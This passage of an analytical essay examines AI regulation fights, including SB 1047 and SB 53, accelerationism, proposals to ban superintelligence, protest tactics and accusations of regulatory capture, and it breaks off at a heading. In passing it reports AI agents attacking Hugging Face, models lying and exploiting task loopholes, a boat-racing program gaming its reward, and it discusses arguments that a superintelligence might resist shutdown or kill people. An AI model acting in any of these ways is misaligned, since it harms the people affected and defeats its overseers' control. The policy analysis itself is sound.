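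The bill would therefore not have ended open-source AI. It would not have covered even the largest open model Meta had published, Llama 3.1, which Meta reported training with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than two-fifths of the threshold. The serious objection concerned future models. If Meta had decided that publishing them was too great a legal risk, the start-up and the university would have lost a free model to build on, even though the bill placed no duties on them.

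Opponents also argued that legislators should regulate the uses of AI instead of the models. They complained that the bill's vague wording left developers afraid of liability for what customers did, Fortune (2024) reported. Andrew Ng told the magazine that there were sensible proposals for regulation but this was not one of them. Wiener called the bill a "light touch, basic safety bill". Regulating uses works well when a misuse is limited and a court can punish it afterwards, but less well for an attack that kills thousands. The developer is also often the only party that can test a model before anyone else has it.

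### Andreessen and the accelerationists

The year before the bill, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the most combative case against such laws. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) argued that human intelligence has improved nearly every part of life and that AI will extend it, so developing AI is a moral obligation. He wanted companies to build as fast as they could and "no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever". He dismissed the fear of extinction as a category error, arguing that AI is code that people own and control and has no desires of its own. He accepted that AI will help criminals, but thought existing laws and better defences could deal with them. He thought the greatest risk was that China would dominate AI.

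Andreessen's claim about desires is weaker than it looks, because a program can pursue a target its owner never chose without being alive, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face in 2026. He had a stronger point when he asked what observation would prove the fear of extinction wrong, since many people who hold that fear have not said.

In October 2023 Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in which he called preventing life-saving AI "a form of murder". He also listed enemies, which he described as bad ideas rather than bad people. The list, which 404 Media quoted, included existential risk, sustainability, tech ethics and risk management.

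The murder argument, which is about deaths that earlier AI would have prevented, has some force. If AI could save a million lives a year, a year's delay would mean a million more deaths. But if the delay also cut the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save eight million of the eight billion people alive, on average. Both figures are invented, and the conclusion depends on which is closer to the truth. Andreessen could ignore the second only because he had already ruled out extinction.

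By then accelerationism had a movement of its own. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, to a May 2022 Twitter post by a user called Beff Jezos, who later turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the AI hardware company Extropic. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, he starts from a physics theory that matter tends to arrange itself to capture and use energy. He regards life, intelligence and markets as products of this process, and concludes that people should help it along. Even if the physics is right, the conclusion does not follow, because the fact that matter tends to do something is not a reason to want it. Andreessen's economic argument does not need this premise, though he listed Beff Jezos among the manifesto's "patron saints".

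Supporters of e/acc call their opponents "doomers" or "decels" (decelerationists). Dirt, a culture newsletter, also records "safetycels", a term for people who put safety first that echoes the insult "incel". These labels group together people who want different things. Andreessen used "doomer" for people who fear extinction and for those who worry about misinformation or lost jobs. An engineer who wanted annual audits of $100 million models could be called a decel without expecting a disaster or wanting AI to stop. The names people choose for themselves can mislead too. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* observes that both e/acc and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, let followers present themselves as deep-thinking benefactors.

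### Whether the bootlegger test applies to investors

Andreessen applied Yandle's idea of Baptists and bootleggers to AI. The Baptists were people who sincerely feared disaster, and the bootleggers were chief executives who would profit if regulation protected them from start-ups and open source. He argued that the bootleggers usually win, and gave the example of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform of 2010. The largest banks grew larger after the act, but this does not show that the law caused their growth.

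He then counted many of the Baptists as bootleggers because universities, think tanks and campaign groups employed them. He wrote that AI safety researchers "are paid to be doomers". He also called concern about AI risk a cult and suggested that some developers warn of danger to advertise the importance of their work. Yandle's bootlegger gains from the rule itself, so drawing a salary is a much looser test, under which a cancer researcher who warns against smoking would also count as a bootlegger.

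If a salary makes someone a bootlegger, so must an investment in AI companies. Andreessen ended his essay by saying that he and his firm were "thrilled to back" AI engineers. The firm also invested in Mistral, a French company that publishes open-weight models. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, pointed out that Andreessen never examined his own motives, although he would grow richer if AI succeeded. Disconnect, a newsletter critical of the technology industry, made the same objection.

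Yandle's pattern applies equally to coalitions for and against a rule. Some of the bill's opponents cared about free research, others had investments to protect, and the two groups needed each other. Andreessen wrote that identifying people's motives was not enough and that their arguments deserved an answer. His own arguments deserve one too, because his financial interest in AI does not make him wrong about the harm of delay.

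### Who supported the bill and who opposed it

| Participant | Position | Interest at stake | Did the position fit the interest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed, preferring federal rules | Avoiding costs and liability | Yes |
| Google | Opposed | Avoiding costs and liability | Yes |
| Meta | Opposed, citing harm to open source | Freedom to publish its weights | Yes |
| Anthropic | Cautiously favourable after the August amendments | Avoiding costs and liability | Mostly not |
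| Elon Musk | Supported | xAI faced the same duties as its rivals | Mostly not |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Investments in AI companies | Yes |
| Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell | Supported | No obvious gain from the bill | No clear interest |
| Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng | Opposed | Both had AI businesses | Yes |

These positions contradict Andreessen's prediction. If the bill had been designed to protect large developers, OpenAI, Google and Meta should have wanted it, but all three opposed it. They may have wanted a different kind of regulation, such as the federal licensing that Altman had requested in 2023. OpenAI argued that one national standard would be better than separate state laws. A company can sincerely hold that view, but it is also a convenient one because Congress shows no sign of passing such a law.

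Anthropic's position is harder to classify. In July it asked legislators to weaken the bill, particularly by limiting enforcement before harm occurred, and they made some of the changes. In August Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. Anthropic already had a safety policy much like the plan in the bill, so complying would have cost it less than a company without one. But OpenAI and Google had also published such policies, and they opposed the bill.

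Musk said that supporting the bill was a tough call. xAI was building a model large enough for the bill to cover, but his rivals would have faced the same burden, and he was already suing one of them.

Some of the best evidence of sincerity came from employees. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had refused to sign a strict non-disclosure agreement even though he expected to lose his equity. He and another former researcher, William Saunders, criticized OpenAI's opposition to the bill, according to TechCrunch. More than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies also asked Newsom to sign it.

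Academics disagreed about the bill. Li, a Stanford professor known for her work on computer vision, warned that it would harm universities and open source. She had founded World Labs, a start-up in which Andreessen's firm invested. The investment is worth mentioning alongside her opinion, but universities depend on models like Llama regardless of who funds her company.

### The dispute over Dan Hendrycks

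The sharpest personal attack was on Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had published the 2023 statement on extinction. Its lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, sponsored the bill with Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, and the three groups responded to the veto together in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Hendrycks also advised xAI, but TIME reported that he held no equity there and was paid $1 a year.

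Dan Hendrycks had a stake in Gray Swan, a company he had co-founded to sell AI safety tools. He testified for the bill before a legislative committee on 2 July 2024, and Gray Swan launched publicly two weeks later. In *California's Controversial AI Bill*, an article for the website Pirate Wires, Friedman argued that Hendrycks had helped write a law that would create customers for his own company.

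Hendrycks replied that the auditors required by the bill would check whether a developer had followed its plan, much as an accounting firm would, and that Gray Swan did not intend to offer such audits. Pirate Wires answered that developers might still buy Gray Swan's testing tools to produce the data for an audit. That is plausible, although few companies trained models large enough to need an audit. The claim that Hendrycks's organization wrote the bill "in all but name" is less well supported. The organization's policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that it gave technical advice and that Wiener's office made the final decisions. Pirate Wires also corrected its account of how the bill dealt with auditors.

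On 25 July, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company said it took no position on the bill and would not become a compliance auditor. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the bill, valued his shares at about $20 million, but any valuation of such a new company is uncertain.

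The critics had found a real conflict of interest, and if Hendrycks had not disclosed it before he testified, he should have. Giving up the stake cost him financially, which was some evidence of his sincerity, though weaker than if he had done it before anyone complained. His friends at the company could still profit, and his reputation could still benefit. None of this affects whether independent audits are a good idea.

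Hendrycks then challenged the billionaire investors who opposed the bill to prove their own motives by selling their stakes, but they did not. Their financial interest was much larger than his, and critics who thought his stake relevant had no reason to overlook theirs. But he could leave Gray Swan and keep his job, while a venture capitalist who sold every AI investment would be giving up much of his business. The investors' refusal is therefore weak evidence that they did not believe what they said.

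### The veto and the law that followed

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill mainly because it used size and cost to decide which models to regulate. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, so it could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's basic functions, even if no one used it in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

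Wiener complained, in a post quoted by TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, that Newsom faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The two criticisms are compatible, since a rule can cover some models it shouldn't and miss others it should. But if Newsom was worried about small models, he could have asked for a broader bill.

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 made his point about cost look stronger. R1 was based on a model whose final training run had cost about $5.6 million in computing power, by the company's own account. From 2027 the California agency could have lowered the threshold for computing operations but not removed the $100 million minimum training cost, so a model that cheap would have stayed outside the law however dangerous it was.

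Newsom's motives also came under attack. Aaronson, in *Sad times for AI safety*, called Newsom's explanation for the veto disingenuous and reported predictions that he would follow his political ambitions or his strongest lobbyists. Business groups had wanted the veto, and CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked him for it, but this does not show that they changed his mind.

Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, to help design better rules. Wiener drew on their work for a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but relied on disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish their safety policies, and all covered developers must report serious incidents to the state. The law protects employees who report dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million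 per violation. It does not require a shutdown mechanism, and legislators removed a plan for independent audits before passing it.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored SB 1047, sponsored this bill too. OpenAI did not endorse it and instead asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules. Andreessen Horowitz continued to oppose state-by-state regulation and would later spend heavily on elections. Anthropic's endorsement is weaker evidence of sincerity than its letter on SB 1047, because the company already published most of what the new law required.

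## The campaign to ban superintelligence

Most campaigners against superintelligence have no AI product to sell, so the commercial motives alleged in the fight over SB 1047 mostly do not apply to them. Critics instead accuse them of thinking like a religious sect, serving their donors, or enjoying the importance that comes with predicting disaster. Some also hold them partly responsible for violence against AI companies.

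### Four proposals

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, two months after the pause letter that inspired its name. PauseAI (2024) wants a treaty under which developers could train general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee safety. Unlike the 2023 letter, PauseAI defines a model as too powerful if it has more than a trillion parameters, takes more than 10^25 operations to train, or is likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities.

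On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter, published a shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports building it and scientists broadly agree that developers can do so safely and keep it under control. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, among the first signers. The number of signatures later reached 71,390, including 5,000 from people who signed the same petition through the campaign group Ekō.

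The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has studied the dangers of superintelligence for two decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty as an example of how the Statement's prohibition could be put into practice.

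Stop AI, which two former PauseAI activists founded in 2024, demands the most. In a proposal it circulated in 2025, the group asked governments to destroy every general-purpose model at or above GPT-4's level and never allow another.

| Proposal | What would stop | Who would have to stop | For how long | How anyone would check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Training of general models more powerful than GPT-4 | Developers everywhere, under a treaty signed by all UN members | Until developers can guarantee safety and the public can control the models, or forever if they cannot | An international agency, chip tracking, inspections, energy monitoring and whistleblowers |
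| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Everyone, by implication | Until both conditions hold | Not specified |
| MIRI | Training above 10^24 operations, and research that leads towards superintelligence | All countries, led by the United States and China | Possibly decades | Chip registers, inspectors in data centres, interviews with researchers, and intelligence agencies |
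| Stop AI | All general-purpose AI at GPT-4's level, including existing models | American companies first, then those in China and Russia | Permanently | Chip tracking like that for nuclear supplies, and a new federal agency |

The Statement is the easiest to sign because it specifies the least. It does not define when work on a better model becomes work on superintelligence, so a company could sincerely claim that its work is permitted. It also does not name anyone to decide when scientists agree or the public approves. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the institute's own polling found 64% agreement with the ban, but a poll cannot determine how much support would be enough to lift it.

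MIRI's treaty would let people keep using existing AI models, whereas Stop AI would take them away, as far as that is possible once weights are public.

### How the MIRI treaty would work

Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10^24 operations and requiring approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. That limit is a hundredth of the threshold in SB 1047. The ban would have stopped OpenAI from training gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in 2025, which took about 5 × 10^24 operations.

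Training the most advanced AI models takes thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them, so governments could enforce the limit by controlling the chips. Police and intelligence agencies would look for existing chips using supply records, power consumption and informants, and would track new ones from the factory. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

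A limit on computing power becomes weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and developers could then achieve it without approval. MIRI's researchers would therefore also prohibit research that makes general AI more capable. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think governments would need to watch only the thousands or tens of thousands of people who have the relevant skills.

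They argue that partial agreements would achieve little. An American pause might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before someone else did. If members found a country working towards superintelligence, they would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt or slow the work.

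The treaty would last until researchers had solved problems of alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) for years in a row and agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. These conditions are more specific than the Statement's, but someone would still have to judge whether developers had met them. At first, that would presumably be a council of two members, the United States and China.

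Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would forgo useful AI, give up America's lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and create powers that governments could abuse. They answer the concern about abuse by arguing that the present course is worse, because superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. But this would happen only if those people could control the technology, which Scher and colleagues doubt, so their answer will appeal most to readers who are more optimistic about alignment than they are.

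### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI's public work, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", humanity will go extinct.

They begin with the claim that developers can reach superintelligence. Some researchers expect present methods to stall first. If they do, the danger is further away, but it would return as soon as someone found a method that worked.

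Yudkowsky and Soares then claim that developers cannot choose such a system's goals. These would emerge from training, and nobody can read a model's weights well enough to know what its goals are. They compare training with evolution, which favoured people who had children but produced people who use contraception.

Critics reply that evolution had no plan, whereas developers can test a model, find its faults and train it again. Current models also do what people ask most of the time. Scher and colleagues respond that developers still cannot stop users from persuading models to ignore their restrictions, or stop models from lying and exploiting loopholes in their tasks. These failures show that control over current models is imperfect, but they do not show whether control would fail disastrously in a stronger system.

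The next claim is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, either to stop people from building a rival or as a side effect of taking the resources people need to live. The main objection is that sparing people would take such a small share of its vast resources that it might leave them the Earth if it cared about them even slightly. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers would manage to instil even that much concern, and a distorted version of it might lead a system to keep people alive in conditions they would hate.

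Finally, they claim that people would lose the conflict, and that nobody would survive to learn from the failure as engineers usually do. Some who disagree expect capabilities to rise gradually enough for developers to learn from the failures of weaker systems. Others, such as Mark Zuckerberg, expect several systems of similar strength to check one another. Much depends on whether lessons from a system that people can switch off still apply to one that could stop them from doing so, and nobody can test this safely.

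Even if all four claims are true, they do not by themselves justify a ban. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which reconstructs the book's reasoning, identifies two further claims the case needs: that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe, and that governments must adopt it now. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for these two much less fully than for the first four. Someone who accepted the danger could still prefer strict licensing, or a pause later, when researchers would have more capable systems to study.

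However, one can argue for a ban without the near certainty of the book's title. Suppose a reader thinks each of the four claims about the danger is 70% likely, given the ones before it. The chance that all four are true is then 0.7^4, or about 24%. Yudkowsky and Soares would consider that far too low, but Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of extinction justifies a halt.

### What a delay would cost

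Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* first made Meindertsma worry about AI, but Bostrom has since developed Andreessen's point that delaying AI could lead to deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he points out that 170,000 people die every day, and replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, where refusing the operation is also dangerous.

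The simplest version of the argument, which is not Bostrom's own, compares the lives a delay would lose with the lives it would save. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. If superintelligence would have saved them all, a year's delay loses 62 million lives. A delay that lowers the chance of extinction by *p* saves 8.2 billion × *p* lives on average. A year's delay therefore saves as many lives as it loses when *p* is 62 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.75 percentage points.

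This calculation assumes that AI would immediately prevent every death, and it counts only people alive today. Both assumptions make delay look worse. If AI prevented only a quarter of deaths in its first year, the break-even point would fall to about 0.19 percentage points. If the calculation also included future generations, a far smaller reduction in risk could justify the wait, because extinction would prevent them from ever living.

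On the same assumptions, a long halt is much harder to defend than a short one. About 1.24 billion people would die during a twenty-year halt at the current death rate, so the halt would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 15 percentage points to be justified. Someone who put the risk at 10% could not justify it even if it removed the risk entirely, though someone who agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares that the risk is much higher easily could. Scher and colleagues propose a halt of possibly decades and treat a 10% risk as sufficient reason for it. Their position therefore requires counting future generations, or assuming that AI would save fewer lives than the calculation does.

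Bostrom counts years of life instead of deaths. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and might have 1,400 with it if medicine kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Launching superintelligence immediately, with a probability *x* of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so if *x* is below about 97%. Because this model compares launching immediately with never launching, it counts against Stop AI's permanent ban but not against PauseAI or MIRI, who would allow superintelligence once it was safe.

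Bostrom's later models include the option of waiting while safety improves. In these models, the best delay is usually under ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. If safety research makes almost no progress, waiting achieves little, so it is often best to launch early, or never to launch if the risk is extremely high. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a nearly final system to test, so he often favours developing that system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full use.

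MIRI's researchers want to stop before anyone trains a superintelligence. Once one exists, they argue, governments would have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it, which would require more intrusive monitoring. Bostrom's plan also depends on a company or government choosing not to use a finished superintelligence while rivals are close behind.

Bostrom does not recommend a policy. He lists ways a pause could backfire, for example by moving development into secret or military projects, or by letting chips and methods improve until progress resumes too quickly for anyone to adapt. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* answers that a pause should be international and cover only the largest general models. In a preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom also warns that he has left out other factors that affect the best timing overall.

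In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström nevertheless treats the paper as an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he has more to gain from faster medical progress than most people, but he fears AI may kill him before he is 65. Many people also want their children to outlive them and the world to continue, and counting only their own remaining years ignores those wishes.

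### Faith, money and status

In 2023, Andreessen called concern about AI risk a cult. The comparison has an obvious appeal to critics, since campaigners predict the end of the world and urge people to act before it is too late. Stop AI describes superintelligence as a "digital AI god". It also wants every member of its proposed federal agency to believe that controlling such a system is impossible, which would exclude any researcher who had found evidence that it is possible.

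A prediction can be true even if it resembles a religious belief. Scientists who warned about nuclear war also described a possible end of civilisation and asked people to prevent it. A more useful test is what evidence would change a campaigner's mind. MIRI and the signers of the Statement name conditions for lifting their proposed bans, although they may never agree that anyone has met them. Stop AI demands proof that a system will stay safe forever and maintains that no experiment could provide it, so no evidence could satisfy the group.

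The charge of donor influence is easier to check. The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 show that one donor supplied 99% of its revenue, but the money was probably the institute's own originally. The institute received $45.2 million from the Lightcone Foundation, a related organisation whose board includes the institute's executive director. According to Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile in a database of grant-makers, the institute set up the foundation with a $162.6 million grant. Kindora dates the grant to 2025, but the institute began that year with only $5.1 million in net assets, so it probably moved the money earlier.

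Much of this wealth probably came from Vitalik Buterin. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, values his 2021 donation at $665.8 million. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* calls him its largest donor "by far" and says he has no role in its decisions. That is the institute's own account, but a donor who has already given money unconditionally cannot threaten to withdraw it. Buterin's "soft pause" of one or two years is also milder than the ban the institute wants.

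The institute acknowledges that one donor, its co-founder and board member Jaan Tallinn, influences its positions. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, so a ban could cost him money. The institute says it takes no donations from large technology companies or from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In 2025 it paid board members $470,826 through payroll and $333,185 in consulting fees, so some of the people who set the institute's policy also earn money from it.

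The institute's influence over other groups is a more serious concern. Goldman (2026) reports in the Fortune article *Pause AI and Stop AI* that the institute is PauseAI's largest single funder. In May 2026 it published a recommended grant of $200,000 to PauseAI US, a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore. It also funds the publisher of Transformer, a newsletter that disclosed this in *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Several organisations can therefore appear to support a ban independently while relying partly on the same funder. This does not show that the institute tells them what to say, since a funder may choose groups that already agree with it.

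Few activists can be campaigning for the money. PauseAI set out to raise €21,000 to give at least ten volunteers €175 a month in 2026. In *AMA*, an appeal for donations, Elmore budgeted $260,000 a year for salaries at PauseAI US.

Status is harder to rule out as a motive, because campaigners need attention to succeed. Many have given something up. Meindertsma put his job as head of a software company on hold, and Stop AI's members have risked prison. These actions are evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can also enjoy the admiration of fellow activists.

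### Civil disobedience

PauseAI holds legal protests and lobbies politicians. Stop AI's founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, wanted to break the law without violence, and Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out." UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) compares Stop AI's methods with those of Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, two British environmental groups.

Stop AI has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reports three arrests for trespassing at one demonstration. In November 2025 a member of the activists' defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena while he was speaking on stage at a theatre. Reichstadter, who had also held a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, went to jail in December for allegedly defying a court order to stay away from OpenAI.

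Stop AI bases its strategy on research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who found that peaceful movements nearly always succeeded once 3.5% of the population took part. In the United States that would be about 12 million people. Chenoweth studied campaigns to bring down governments and win independence, so the figure may not apply to a campaign for a new law. Stop AI tries to make its campaign fit this research by calling the American government tyrannical for failing to protect people from AI.

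Stop AI also claims that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly blocking offices and data centres. This is implausible, because police can clear a doorway and engineers can work elsewhere. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, one of its organisers described the sit-in more modestly, as a way to be a nuisance to the company and draw public attention.

### Whether warnings of extinction encourage violence

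In November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner was threatening to go to its offices and "murder people". He had allegedly assaulted another of Stop AI's leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. Stop AI expelled him and warned OpenAI and the police. No attack followed. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing in July 2026.

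On 10 April 2026 someone tried to firebomb Altman's home. Police suspect a 20-year-old man who also allegedly tried to break the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. PauseAI said he had posted 34 messages on its public Discord server in two years and that none explicitly called for violence. In one he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Stop AI said he asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

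Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, blamed the campaigners' language. She accepted that Elmore has never advocated violence, but argued that "apocalyptic AI rhetoric" can radicalise anxious young people looking for a purpose. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing groups that want regulation or a pause with those that want to destroy technology by force. He thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups.

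Weiss-Blatt's claim is about effects, so it could be true even if the groups are sincere. But the suspect's messages are weak evidence for the claim, because someone who is already frightened or violent may seek out such a forum.

The way some campaigners argue is a stronger reason for concern. Stop AI tells its supporters that criminal records won't matter "if we're all dead". Someone could use the same reasoning to excuse much worse crimes. The group rules out violence mainly because it "will not work", which may not restrain a person who thinks it will. A firmer reason would be that nobody may attack other people over a disputed prediction, whether or not the attack would succeed.

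In a March 2023 essay for TIME, Yudkowsky wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce an international ban. He was describing enforcement by governments and did not condone attacks by individuals. But a reader who shared his view of the danger and had given up on governments might ignore that distinction.

None of this shows that the warnings are false, and people who believe them have good reason to keep giving them. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organising matters more after the attack because it gives people "something other than violence to do". Lubrano made a related point about the Luddites, the English textile workers who turned to violence after their complaints were ignored. If Sizemore is right, weakening the protest groups would make attacks more likely, whereas Weiss-Blatt's argument implies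 that quieter campaigners would make them rarer, but two incidents are too few to test either claim.

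## The charge of regulatory capture against Anthropic, and the election money

Anthropic sells the technology it warns about, unlike most campaigners for a ban. In October 2025 a White House adviser accused the company of spreading fear to win rules that would hurt start-ups. The dispute over those rules then moved into the 2026 congressional elections, where two rival groups with money from the AI industry spent more than $110 million.

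### The exchange of October 2025

On 13 October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published a speech titled *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but Clark said that people who look closely at AI find "a real and mysterious creature". He was optimistic that the technology would go far and that people could make it work for them. He was also "deeply afraid", because developers don't fully understand these systems, which are beginning to help build their successors. His requests were modest. He wanted the public to force AI companies to share data on employment, monitor harm to children and mental health, and publish what they know about systems that pursue the wrong goals.

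David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, answered the next day on X. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes his claim that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Clark found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. But Clark had also questioned motives in the speech, saying that some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to persuade the public that AI was just a tool.

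A week later Dario Amodei replied, without naming Sacks, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He listed policies on which Anthropic and the administration agreed. He also wrote that start-ups were among the company's most important customers and that "damaging that ecosystem makes no sense for us."

Sacks's charge contains three claims that can be checked separately: that Anthropic lobbied for particular rules, that those rules burden its rivals more than they burden Anthropic, and that its leaders do not really feel the fear they express.

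### The rules Anthropic wanted

Anthropic admits the lobbying. Amodei wrote that the company had supported SB 53, California's disclosure law, and had proposed an early version of the law's exemption for smaller companies. It had also opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, although he said he would prefer a single federal standard.

There is much less evidence that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for state regulation. States had passed more than 100 AI laws by December 2025, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), and most dealt with deepfakes or required companies to disclose how their models work. The Senate rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, and one company's lobbying can hardly explain that margin. SB 53 also grew out of SB 1047, which Anthropic had asked legislators to weaken.

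On the second claim, Amodei wrote that SB 53 exempts any company with yearly revenue below $500 million, but smaller developers of the models it covers must still report serious incidents. Few start-ups can afford to train such a model, and those that build products on another company's model have no duties under the law. The rivals that must publish safety policies are companies such as OpenAI and Google, which had already done so.

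The law could still be a greater burden on a growing challenger. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take 1% of revenue at a company that had just reached $500 million, and about 0.07% at one earning $7 billion, which was Anthropic's annual rate when Amodei wrote. Even 1% seems too small to keep a competitor out, though.

Sacks would have had a stronger case if he had cited Anthropic's support for tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and for measures against distillation (Anthropic, 2026). Both policies would hold back Chinese developers, some of whom compete with Anthropic, and would cost the company little. But the national security argument for them does not depend on who profits, and Amodei says the company gave up significant revenue when it stopped selling to firms under Chinese control.

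In the same July 2026 announcement, Anthropic went well beyond disclosure and asked for governments to be able to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. That power could help incumbents more than SB 53 does, because a large company can absorb a delay that might ruin a smaller one with a single product. The effect would depend on which models the rules covered and how quickly officials decided.

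### Whether the fear is sincere

The best evidence for sincerity is a December 2016 post that Clark recalls in his speech. He and Amodei, who both worked at OpenAI then, wrote about a program they had trained to play a boat-racing game. The program earned points for hitting targets, so instead of finishing the race it drove in circles, crashing and catching fire, to hit the same target repeatedly. Amodei said at the time that the boat explained the safety problem. Anthropic did not exist until 2021, so the two men did not invent this worry to protect it. The post does not show how strong their fear is now, or whether they describe it accurately.

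Someone who agrees with Sacks could also quote the speech. Clark told his audience that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things" and urged them to tell far more people what worried them. This is a political strategy that depends partly on alarm. However, people who sincerely expected a disaster would also want a strategy to prevent it.

It is harder to explain why people who fear AI keep building it. The journalist Derek Thompson asked Clark about this in an interview, noting that Anthropic had compared AI to nuclear weapons, which American law does not let private companies build. According to Thompson, Clark answered that AI is like a factory that makes cars, scooters and nuclear weapons all at once, and that society has to decide how to govern such factories. That is a reason not to treat AI exactly like a weapon, but it does not explain why people who fear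 the factory should run one. Anthropic's leaders have usually argued that others would build the technology anyway, and less carefully. They may be right, but the argument also supports what the company wants to do.

Anthropic's strained relations with the White House count somewhat against the charge, since a company that wants to capture regulators normally tries to stay on good terms with them. Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* that Amodei was in Washington in December 2025 trying to repair the relationship. But a company could quarrel with one administration while seeking favourable laws from the states.

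Some of Anthropic's defenders had a financial interest in the company. Fortune (2025) reported that Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and said that Greylock, the venture capital firm where he is a partner, had invested in it.

### Sacks's investments

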